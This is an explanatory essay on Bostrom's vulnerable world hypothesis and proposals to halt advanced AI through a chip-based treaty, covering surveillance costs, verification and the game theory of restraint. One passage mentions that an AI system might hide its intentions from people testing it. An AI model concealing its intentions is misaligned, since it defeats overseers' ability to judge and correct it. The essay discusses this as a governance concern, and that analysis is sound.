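The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes their actions. Second, there is no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Most care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

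### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Bostrom imagines a history in which Szilard also realised that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep this secret. But if he asked other physicists to stop publishing and didn't explain why, few would listen, and if he did explain, he would be spreading the secret himself. Suppose he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. Universities would have to close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists would try to guess what the danger was. Some would guess correctly, and sooner or later one would talk, perhaps to impress a colleague or protest the ban. If 200 people knew the secret and each had a 1 per cent chance of revealing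 it, the chance of a leak would be 87 per cent. Scientists abroad would also discover it independently.

The authorities could then try to restrict the materials needed to build a bomb. They could not eliminate metal, but they might outlaw glass, seize batteries, raid homes, pay informers and execute offenders on the spot. Even in this scenario, which Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities would be destroyed. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

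The story is invented, but it shows a real difference between suppressing a science and hiding a weapon. Stalin's officials could close genetics laboratories without worrying about what a dismissed geneticist might do at home, but Roosevelt's ban would fail if a single dismissed physicist worked out why he had lost his job.

### Types of vulnerability

| Type | Example | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
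|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | An authority that can restrain states |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Many people profit from acts that each do slight harm | Worldwide rules, often without close surveillance |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people overlook a hidden danger | Better risk assessment, or not going ahead |

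Whether a weapon creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much damage one use does. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

In the "safe first strike" case, Bostrom imagines that navies could easily track missile submarines. During the Cold War, each superpower expected the other's submarines to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Without that expectation, one side might have struck first out of fear alone. In the "worse global warming" case, he imagines the climate warming by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three.

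The "surprising strangelets" are particles that a physics experiment might create and that would convert the planet into strange matter. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but they have made serious errors before. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. In 1942 other scientists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not.

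### Why he sets aside a general halt

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Governments could restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or create an authority that can make states cooperate.

Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". He defines technology so broadly that a complete halt would require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere. If a government managed this, he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A ban on organised research alone would be more feasible, but his objection about stagnation would still apply.

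Bostrom favours giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let countries make bomb material in smaller plants with less energy. More broadly, he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This is worth doing even if people eventually invent everything they can, because a vaccine is more useful if it exists before the engineered virus does. But it would only delay the danger from a weapon that remained easier to use than to defend against.

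Changing people's motives looks even less effective against easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one, ten or many thousands of its members to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of three tenfold ranges, the chance that it lies between half the present residual and all of it is about 10 per cent (log 2 divided by 3). With six ranges, the chance is 5 per cent. Otherwise, either enough people remain after the halving to devastate civilisation, or there were too few to do so before it.

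That leaves policing and global governance. Good domestic policing would not stop a government from striking first, and a world authority could do little against a lone terrorist unless states could find him. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to refuse to monitor its citizens, however much it valued their privacy.

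### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

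The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion, or 1.2 per cent of world output of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The share falls to about 0.8 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. With about 8.3 billion people and output of roughly $120 trillion today, it is just under 1 per cent even at market rates. His claim is therefore about right, but the $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate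 of what such a system would cost now.

Staffing could strain the budget. If the software flags each person once a year and an officer spends five minutes on each flag, the work takes about 690 million hours a year, enough for some 380,000 full-time officers. If it flags each person once a week, the stations need about 20 million officers, whose wages would take about a third of the budget at $20,000 a year each. Bostrom expects savings on ordinary crime to cover the cost of the whole system, which is plausible only if false alarms are rare.

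### What he recommends

Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that it provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. This reason is stronger if the hypothesis is more probable. He does not judge whether these changes would be good on balance, and he says almost nothing about their dangers because he considers them well known.

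Bostrom's practical advice is much milder than the Panopticon. He suggests background checks in some biology laboratories, better tracking of equipment, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. He also discusses building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly unused, since a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to react. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it.

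Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, attacks the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan for reducing risk. Several readers objected online that Bostrom only analyses this policy. Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was loose, but pointed to the summary of Bostrom's paper, which states that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". It is fair to attack this claim about what is necessary, but the claim does not amount to advising governments to issue freedom tags.

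### Whether the cure would be worse

Tabarrok sets aside the intrinsic value of liberty and argues that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe. States have come closer than anyone else to killing on the scale Bostrom has in mind. The Mongol conquests may have killed over a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's. A global regime would have to suppress opponents to stay in power, and it would have reason to develop terrible weapons to deter revolt.

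One reader replied that a state with such powerful surveillance would not need to kill dissidents, because they could not threaten it. Bostrom makes a similar point in a note about rulers with automated police. Tabarrok answered that the paper assumes only software that helps human officials, who would still have the usual fears. His examples are less persuasive for a world state than for the present world, since the Mongols were conquering their neighbours and a world state would have none. The Khmer Rouge are a better example, because they killed mostly their own people and did it without modern surveillance.

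Bostrom's low threshold for devastation creates another difficulty for his proposal. Civilisation might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, but he accepts that a captured world government might never allow an alternative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a black ball, and surveillance would prevent devastation in four out of five such cases. Surveillance then lowers the risk of devastation by 8 percentage points. If it also creates a 3 per cent risk of permanent tyranny, it is worth having only if tyranny is less than about 2.7 times as bad as devastation. People who care mainly about the next century might accept that, but those who care about all future generations probably would not, which is also why Bryan Caplan's warning against world government has carried weight with them.

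### Whether free societies would find the antidote

Tabarrok proposes inventing faster. He assumes that every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine against an engineered virus. If people draw balls one at a time, the antidote has to come out before the black ball, but if many people draw at once, both may come out together. Broad and rapid progress therefore reduces the risk.

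This argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the effect may be small. If people draw balls one at a time from an urn of 100 that contains one black ball and one antidote, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance that it comes out in an earlier batch is still about 45 per cent. They would have to draw 50 at a time to reduce that chance to about 25 per cent.

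Readers also pointed out that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, while a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone. Tabarrok replied that this depends on relative costs, and that an antidote should mean something cheap and powerful enough to counter the threat. His conclusion follows easily from that definition, but he then has no evidence that every black ball has such an antidote. There may be none for nuclear explosions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic, arguing that defences would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

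Robin Hanson doubts that the threat is growing. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely extremes. These arguments weaken the case for acting immediately, but they are less effective against the hypothesis itself, since in the "easy nukes" scenario no trend would have given a warning in 1932.

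### Whether surveillance would create its own enemies

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism adds to the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Later, at a secret military base, she receives a message from another planet and invites its inhabitants to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance radicalises more people, and the added danger justifies more surveillance.

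A novel is weak evidence for how many people would react this way. Some real cases fit, such as Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda, whom the Egyptian authorities tortured in prison in the 1980s. But Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, grew up in a democracy, and the Soviet geneticists who survived Stalin's persecution mostly went back to genetics.

The effect would also have to be very large to defeat a good monitoring system. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attacks, the number of would-be attackers would have to grow a hundredfold for as many to succeed as without it. If it stopped only half, the number would only have to double. Ćirković's argument therefore applies best to surveillance that is harsh but misses many attacks, which may be what a government has while it is building a Panopticon. It also applies to insiders such as Ye, who could betray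 humanity because the state that had ruined her life needed her skills and gave her a transmitter.

### Capture and failure

Governments often misuse much weaker surveillance systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who finds that even democracies with strong courts and oversight frequently fail to protect people's rights when they run surveillance programmes. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before anyone can use the system, and each official sees only the information they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes AI monitors whose memories the operators would wipe. Such designs might prevent abuse by individual officials, but they would do less to restrain a world government that appointed the heads of all the independent bodies.

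In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, one reader suggested that the world might need strong surveillance only during a dangerous period and could relax it afterward. Tabarrok answered that nobody has described a reliable way to take such powers back. Bostrom responds to worries like this by arguing that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. It might, but it would also make a later government's panic more dangerous.

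Even a loyal monitor could miss people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,300 people today. If each of them tried once to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of attempts, 83 cities would be destroyed. If each of them instead tried once to kill billions of people, a system that stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts would still have a 56 per cent chance of letting at least one through.

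The police could also imprison suspected plotters before any attack. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,300 plotters, that would mean 830,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, a test that caught every plotter could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000. A test that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would put 8.3 million innocent people in prison.

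### Policing use and stopping invention

Bostrom argues that very effective surveillance and global governance would together make it safe for research to continue, even if the urn contains a black ball. The authorities would let scientists draw black balls but stop anyone from using them. Ćirković thinks this intervenes too late. He would map the possible technologies in advance, identify those likely to be dangerous, and leave the black balls in the urn. But a map good enough to guide a ban would also show an attacker where to look, which is Szilard's dilemma again, with the secrets of every dangerous field in one place.

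Preventing an invention requires watching far fewer people than policing its use. The world has roughly nine million full-time researchers, about one person in 900, and monitoring them at $140 each would cost under $1.3 billion a year. But one leak can permanently undo the ban, which also gets harder to maintain as neighbouring fields advance. Tabarrok adds that clumsy bans also stop antidotes, and that law-abiding companies obey them while countries such as North Korea do not. Policing use avoids some of these problems because everyone can keep working on defences, but the state has to watch the whole population for as long as the danger lasts. It also offers no protection against a "surprising strangelets" accident, because researchers would cause it themselves with the authorities' approval.

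The two policies could also use the same equipment. Software that can recognise someone assembling a bomb could recognise someone building an unlicensed radio, and Matthew Barnett has used the freedom tag to illustrate what enforcing a lasting ban on AI might require. Japanese firearms barely changed for two centuries under Tokugawa officials, who relied on little more than village registers and had only a few dozen families of gunsmiths to watch. A ruler with a working Panopticon and no foreign rivals would find it much easier to hold back any technology he feared, whether or not it was a black ball.

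## A treaty to halt advanced AI

Bostrom's Panopticon would monitor everyone because, in the worst case, anyone could build the weapon. By contrast, people cannot yet build the most advanced AI systems at home. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. Several groups have therefore proposed that states temporarily halt this one technology worldwide, mainly by controlling the chips.

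Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The halt could last decades, because it would end only once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

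### How much training

Developers train an AI model by running a long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. MIRI's draft limits this number because inspectors can estimate it in advance, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
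|---|---|
| New model, under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report it first, use only approved techniques, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, over 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

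The limit of 10²⁴ is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. By then, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit, and anyone could download many of them. No treaty could recall those copies, so the last rule in the table is meant to stop people from improving them much.

The United States and China would run the scheme through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. In an emergency, a technical body under the Council could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

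### Why chips make a ban conceivable

The draft uses the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, as its benchmark for computing power. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to move these groups there and to register the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

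Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a violator could reach 10²⁴ in a month with about 390 chips, worth some $12 million, and the authorities might well miss a cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The scheme can tolerate some small violations because they set the ceiling well below the level they consider dangerous. A run a thousand times larger would occupy 390,000 chips for a month, and a site that size would be very hard to hide.

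As with uranium mines under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), new factories take years to build, and production already limits how fast AI companies can expand. China has begun to develop its own supply chain, so this bottleneck may not last. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things for inspectors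 to check.

Smugglers have already evaded weaker controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which was campaigning for a chip security law, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips reached China in 2024 despite American export restrictions. If all of them performed like H100s and worked together, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. But those smugglers were evading an American rule that China had no wish to enforce. Under the treaty, the Chinese government would have to find and declare the chips itself. That would be a much better defence than export restrictions if the government were honest, but it would not work at all if the government chose to hide chips.

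Governments could get more security by destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI models. This makes inspection harder, because the same chips can run an old model or train a new one. Inspectors might connect the chips with slow cables, since training needs far more communication between chips than running a model does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its operators would have to switch it off.

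Running existing models now probably contributes more to building superintelligence than Scher and colleagues assumed in August 2025. Reuters reported Anthropic's own estimate that Claude leads a quarter of the work of building the company's next models (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, September 2026). A treaty signed today would probably have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

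### Research, inspection and force

A limit on chips alone would gradually fail, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview scientists who used to work in the banned fields and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have some basic training in AI.

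If a member suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. In 1946, Baruch refused to accept a similar veto over punishment.

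The draft makes up for this partly by letting members act alone. Both powers would keep spying on each other, and every member would offer asylum to people who exposed violations. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", even against a country that had never signed. These range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The coalition would thus claim an authority over AI like that of a world state, but would depend on its members' armed forces to enforce it. Such threats might deter a weak country, but neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chips, but the draft does not include them.

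Leaving the treaty would be much harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and accept that other members might still attack it if it resumed forbidden work.

### Slower development instead of a halt

Before drafting the treaty, MIRI compared four options in its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*: light regulation much like today's, an American national project to build advanced AI first, a stand-off in which countries sabotage each other's projects, and an international "off switch" leading to a halt. MIRI favours the last. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses the same options in a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks the sabotage stand-off looks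 dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend their projects.

Other plans would slow development without stopping it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would limit computing and could tighten the limits as methods improved. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and spend the decade on alignment. Even with this slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

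The deal in *AI 2040* depends on counting chips. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the United States and China would each keep their chips at "whitesites", where the other's auditors could check what the chips were doing. Other auditors would track new chips from the factory. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at whitesites.

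Whether that is enough depends on how many chips China has. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 15,000 chips. If these were all at one hidden site, they could pass MIRI's ceiling in 19 hours and reach a hundred times that amount in 11 weeks, although intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than the percentage.

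Some readers called the chip tracking in *AI 2040* a "global panopticon", and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to them. Their complaint fits the chip register poorly, because the register is a list of industrial equipment. It is a stronger objection to controls on research, which require governments to watch people.

### When it pays to hold back

Carlsmith uses a simple game to ask whether rivals would want such an agreement. In the game, two countries could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it and the rival doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10 per cent, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between your country leading and the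 rival leading.

He puts no values on these worlds. Suppose, for illustration, that a world led by your country is worth 100 to you, one led by the rival 40, the mixed one 70, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Rush | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Average of 50 and 16 = 33 |

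Each country does better by racing if its rival races, and by holding back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to chase a hare. The situation is stable if both countries race or if both hold back. With these values, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could give it that much confidence. Carlsmith warns that expecting a rival to cheat can be self-fulfilling, because it gives a country a reason to cheat first.

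The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if you dislike the rival's world enough. If that world is worth nothing to you and the mixed one is worth 50, holding back together gives you 45 but rushing alone gives you 50, so you would rush whatever the rival did. If the rival reasons the same way, both of you rush and get 25. You would each still prefer an agreement, but only one that detected and punished cheating. If the mixed world is always worth the average of the other two, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the rival's world is worth below about a ninth of your own.

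Rushing together could also be more dangerous than this table assumes. If both countries finish, and each system might independently destroy humanity, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. With the original values, joining the race would then be worth 14 and staying out 16, so holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that rushed. This is Carlsmith's most hopeful case.

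All of this requires governments to believe in the danger. Suppose a government has the original values but thinks rushing carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, with the other risks reduced in proportion. It would value rushing alone at 90 and mutual restraint at about 69, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a global halt. On these numbers, such a government would want an enforceable treaty but would break an unenforced one. The result depends on how much the government minds its rival winning. If it valued the rival's world at 90, it would hold back as long as the rival did.

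A government that sees no risk would rush in every case. It would get 70 from a treaty, the same as from an even race, so it would refuse to sign if it expected to win or wanted the benefits sooner. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than either standard game, because such a player does not even want mutual restraint. Its rival, however worried, would then do better to race as well, getting 33 instead of 16, so one unconvinced great power can be enough to keep both racing.

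### Who would hold the power

Even a treaty that worked could do harm, and Carlsmith mainly fears that it would concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Rival countries have no neutral body to do this. If an American company asked international inspectors to approve a new model, it would have to show them its methods, and the United States would assume that some of the inspectors worked for China. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their research into one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. Either would leave very few people in control of the technology.

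MIRI's draft limits the leaks by banning the largest runs and all new methods, so inspectors would mostly see techniques that are already approved. The difficulty would return when governments wanted to resume developing AI. The draft also gives two countries a great deal of power. The Council can amend the treaty by its own consensus, while other members can only make suggestions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present race is riskier, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They may be right, but they are comparing the treaty with a race that somebody wins and controls. A treaty's institutions and powers could also remain in place after the danger has passed.

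Carlsmith's other main worry is that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian states. Under a halt, the leading country would probably lose some of its lead rather than keep all of it, because its rivals would have time to catch up or would learn its methods through inspections. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this loss, given that an authoritarian state with superintelligence might achieve permanent dominance. He still supports serious work towards international restraint. He expects that a large coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades, mainly because secret research on better methods is hard to detect.

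### The politics in 2026

Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They sketch a slower route that starts with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Governments would then set up secure lines between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would try out inspections and finally agree to a treaty.

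By early October 2026 the two governments had taken a small step in this direction. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

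Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed much milder measures than MIRI's halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026).

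Trump has refused to slow AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026) quoted him as saying that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. He could see danger in AI and still refuse to slow down if he expected to win the race or thought China would cheat.

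Advocates disagree about whether the United States should wait for China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. Both claims could be true, because catching up with a leader is easier than advancing without one. His shorter list of measures includes requiring companies to spend 80 per cent of their computing on serving customers, leaving 20 per cent for research.

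A country can do some of the preparation for a treaty on its own. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, and wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring computing abroad. It also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would also make China less interested in a treaty that kept every country at its current level.

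## How long a ban on AI could hold, and how much surveillance it would need

Scher and colleagues would maintain their halt until AI development can go ahead without the dangers they fear, which might take decades. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that governments could not maintain a ban for that long by agreement alone. He thought a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government, and plausibly a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain.

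He wrote during a public debate that followed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. He took no firm position on a short pause, but objected to the indefinite, worldwide ban that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had demanded. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of similar legal restrictions, which would have no fixed end date and would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

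### How a pause becomes permanent

According to Matthew Barnett, moratoriums on technology either end quickly or turn into law. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them within about two years. In 2014 the American government paused funding for research that makes certain viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017. By contrast, the bans on human cloning and germline editing show no sign of ending. Barnett also counts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among the lasting ones, because a 1963 treaty turned part of it into law. This is a weaker example, since the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961.

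He describes three ways an AI ban could become indefinite. Governments could make it indefinite in law from the start out of the kind of fear many people have of cloning. They could extend a temporary ban, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became a complete phase-out. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that hardly anyone builds it. American companies, for example, may legally build nuclear power stations, but US nuclear capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

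The biologists of 1974 could resume work because they agreed on safety rules for their laboratories. Matthew Barnett expected an AI ban to be harder to lift, because a system might hide its intentions and nobody knows how to prove that it doesn't. People who feared for their jobs might also come to support a ban that safety researchers had asked for. And if chips and methods kept improving during the ban, developers could make several years' progress almost at once when it ended, an effect called "overhang". Carlsmith, who supports restraint, worries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that an overhang would leave society no time to adapt.

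However, cloning and nuclear power were fairly easy to give up. Most people have never wanted to clone themselves, and Germans could burn coal or buy electricity from their neighbours. Matthew Barnett expects AI to be worth far more than either technology, so voters and companies would press much harder to end a ban. His examples show how a ban can outlast its purpose when few people miss the technology, but he needs a separate argument that a ban would also last for AI, which almost every government would want.

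### Tax havens and the reward for cheating

Matthew Barnett argues that without a world government, some country would break a ban on AI, and he compares the problem to tax havens. Governments lose revenue when capital moves to low-tax countries, and they have repeatedly tried to stop it. Havens survive because each one gains by staying outside agreements to end them. A country that developed advanced AI while the others abstained would gain much more, and Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Creating a world government to prevent this might mean going to war with countries that refused to join.

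The more a country gains by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, but would produce only 50 if others caught it cheating and imposed sanctions. If becoming a tax haven would raise its output to 120, a 29 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If secret AI would raise its output to 1,000, the chance must be about 95 per cent.

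This calculation assumes that ten times the output is ten times as good, and it leaves out the danger of the technology. Rulers who thought tenfold wealth only twice as good as what they had, and who believed the AI had an even chance of killing everyone, would expect to gain nothing by cheating, even if nobody could catch them. As in Carlsmith's game, the temptation to cheat depends heavily on whether governments believe in the risk.

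An AI project is also easier to obstruct than a tax haven, because it needs thousands of scarce chips and not just a favourable law. Governments have managed some cooperation even on tax. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large companies, although the G7 countries agreed in 2025 to exempt American ones.

### How fast the ban would erode

A ban would need a police state because the cost of training is falling. In 2023 Matthew Barnett supposed, based on an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, that about 10²⁴ FLOP would eventually be enough to train an AI with human-level abilities. That much computing then cost roughly $1 million. By August 2025 at least 50 models had used more, and none could do nearly all human intellectual work, so the methods of the time were well short of the brain's efficiency. But Barnett's claim was about what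 better methods would eventually allow. If he is right, governments would one day have to lower the training limit in MIRI's draft, which is also 10²⁴ FLOP.

He noted that the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945. Suppose an international ban on making chips raised the price by 1,000 per cent, to 11 times its old level. The price would have to halve about 3.46 times (log₂ 11) to return to that level. At one halving every 2.5 years, that would take 8.6 years.

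Better methods would greatly shorten this. Matthew Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computing needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Combined with the other trend, a halving every 2.5 years, this gives 1/2.5 + 1/0.75 = 1.73 halvings a year, so the effect of the ban would be gone in two years.

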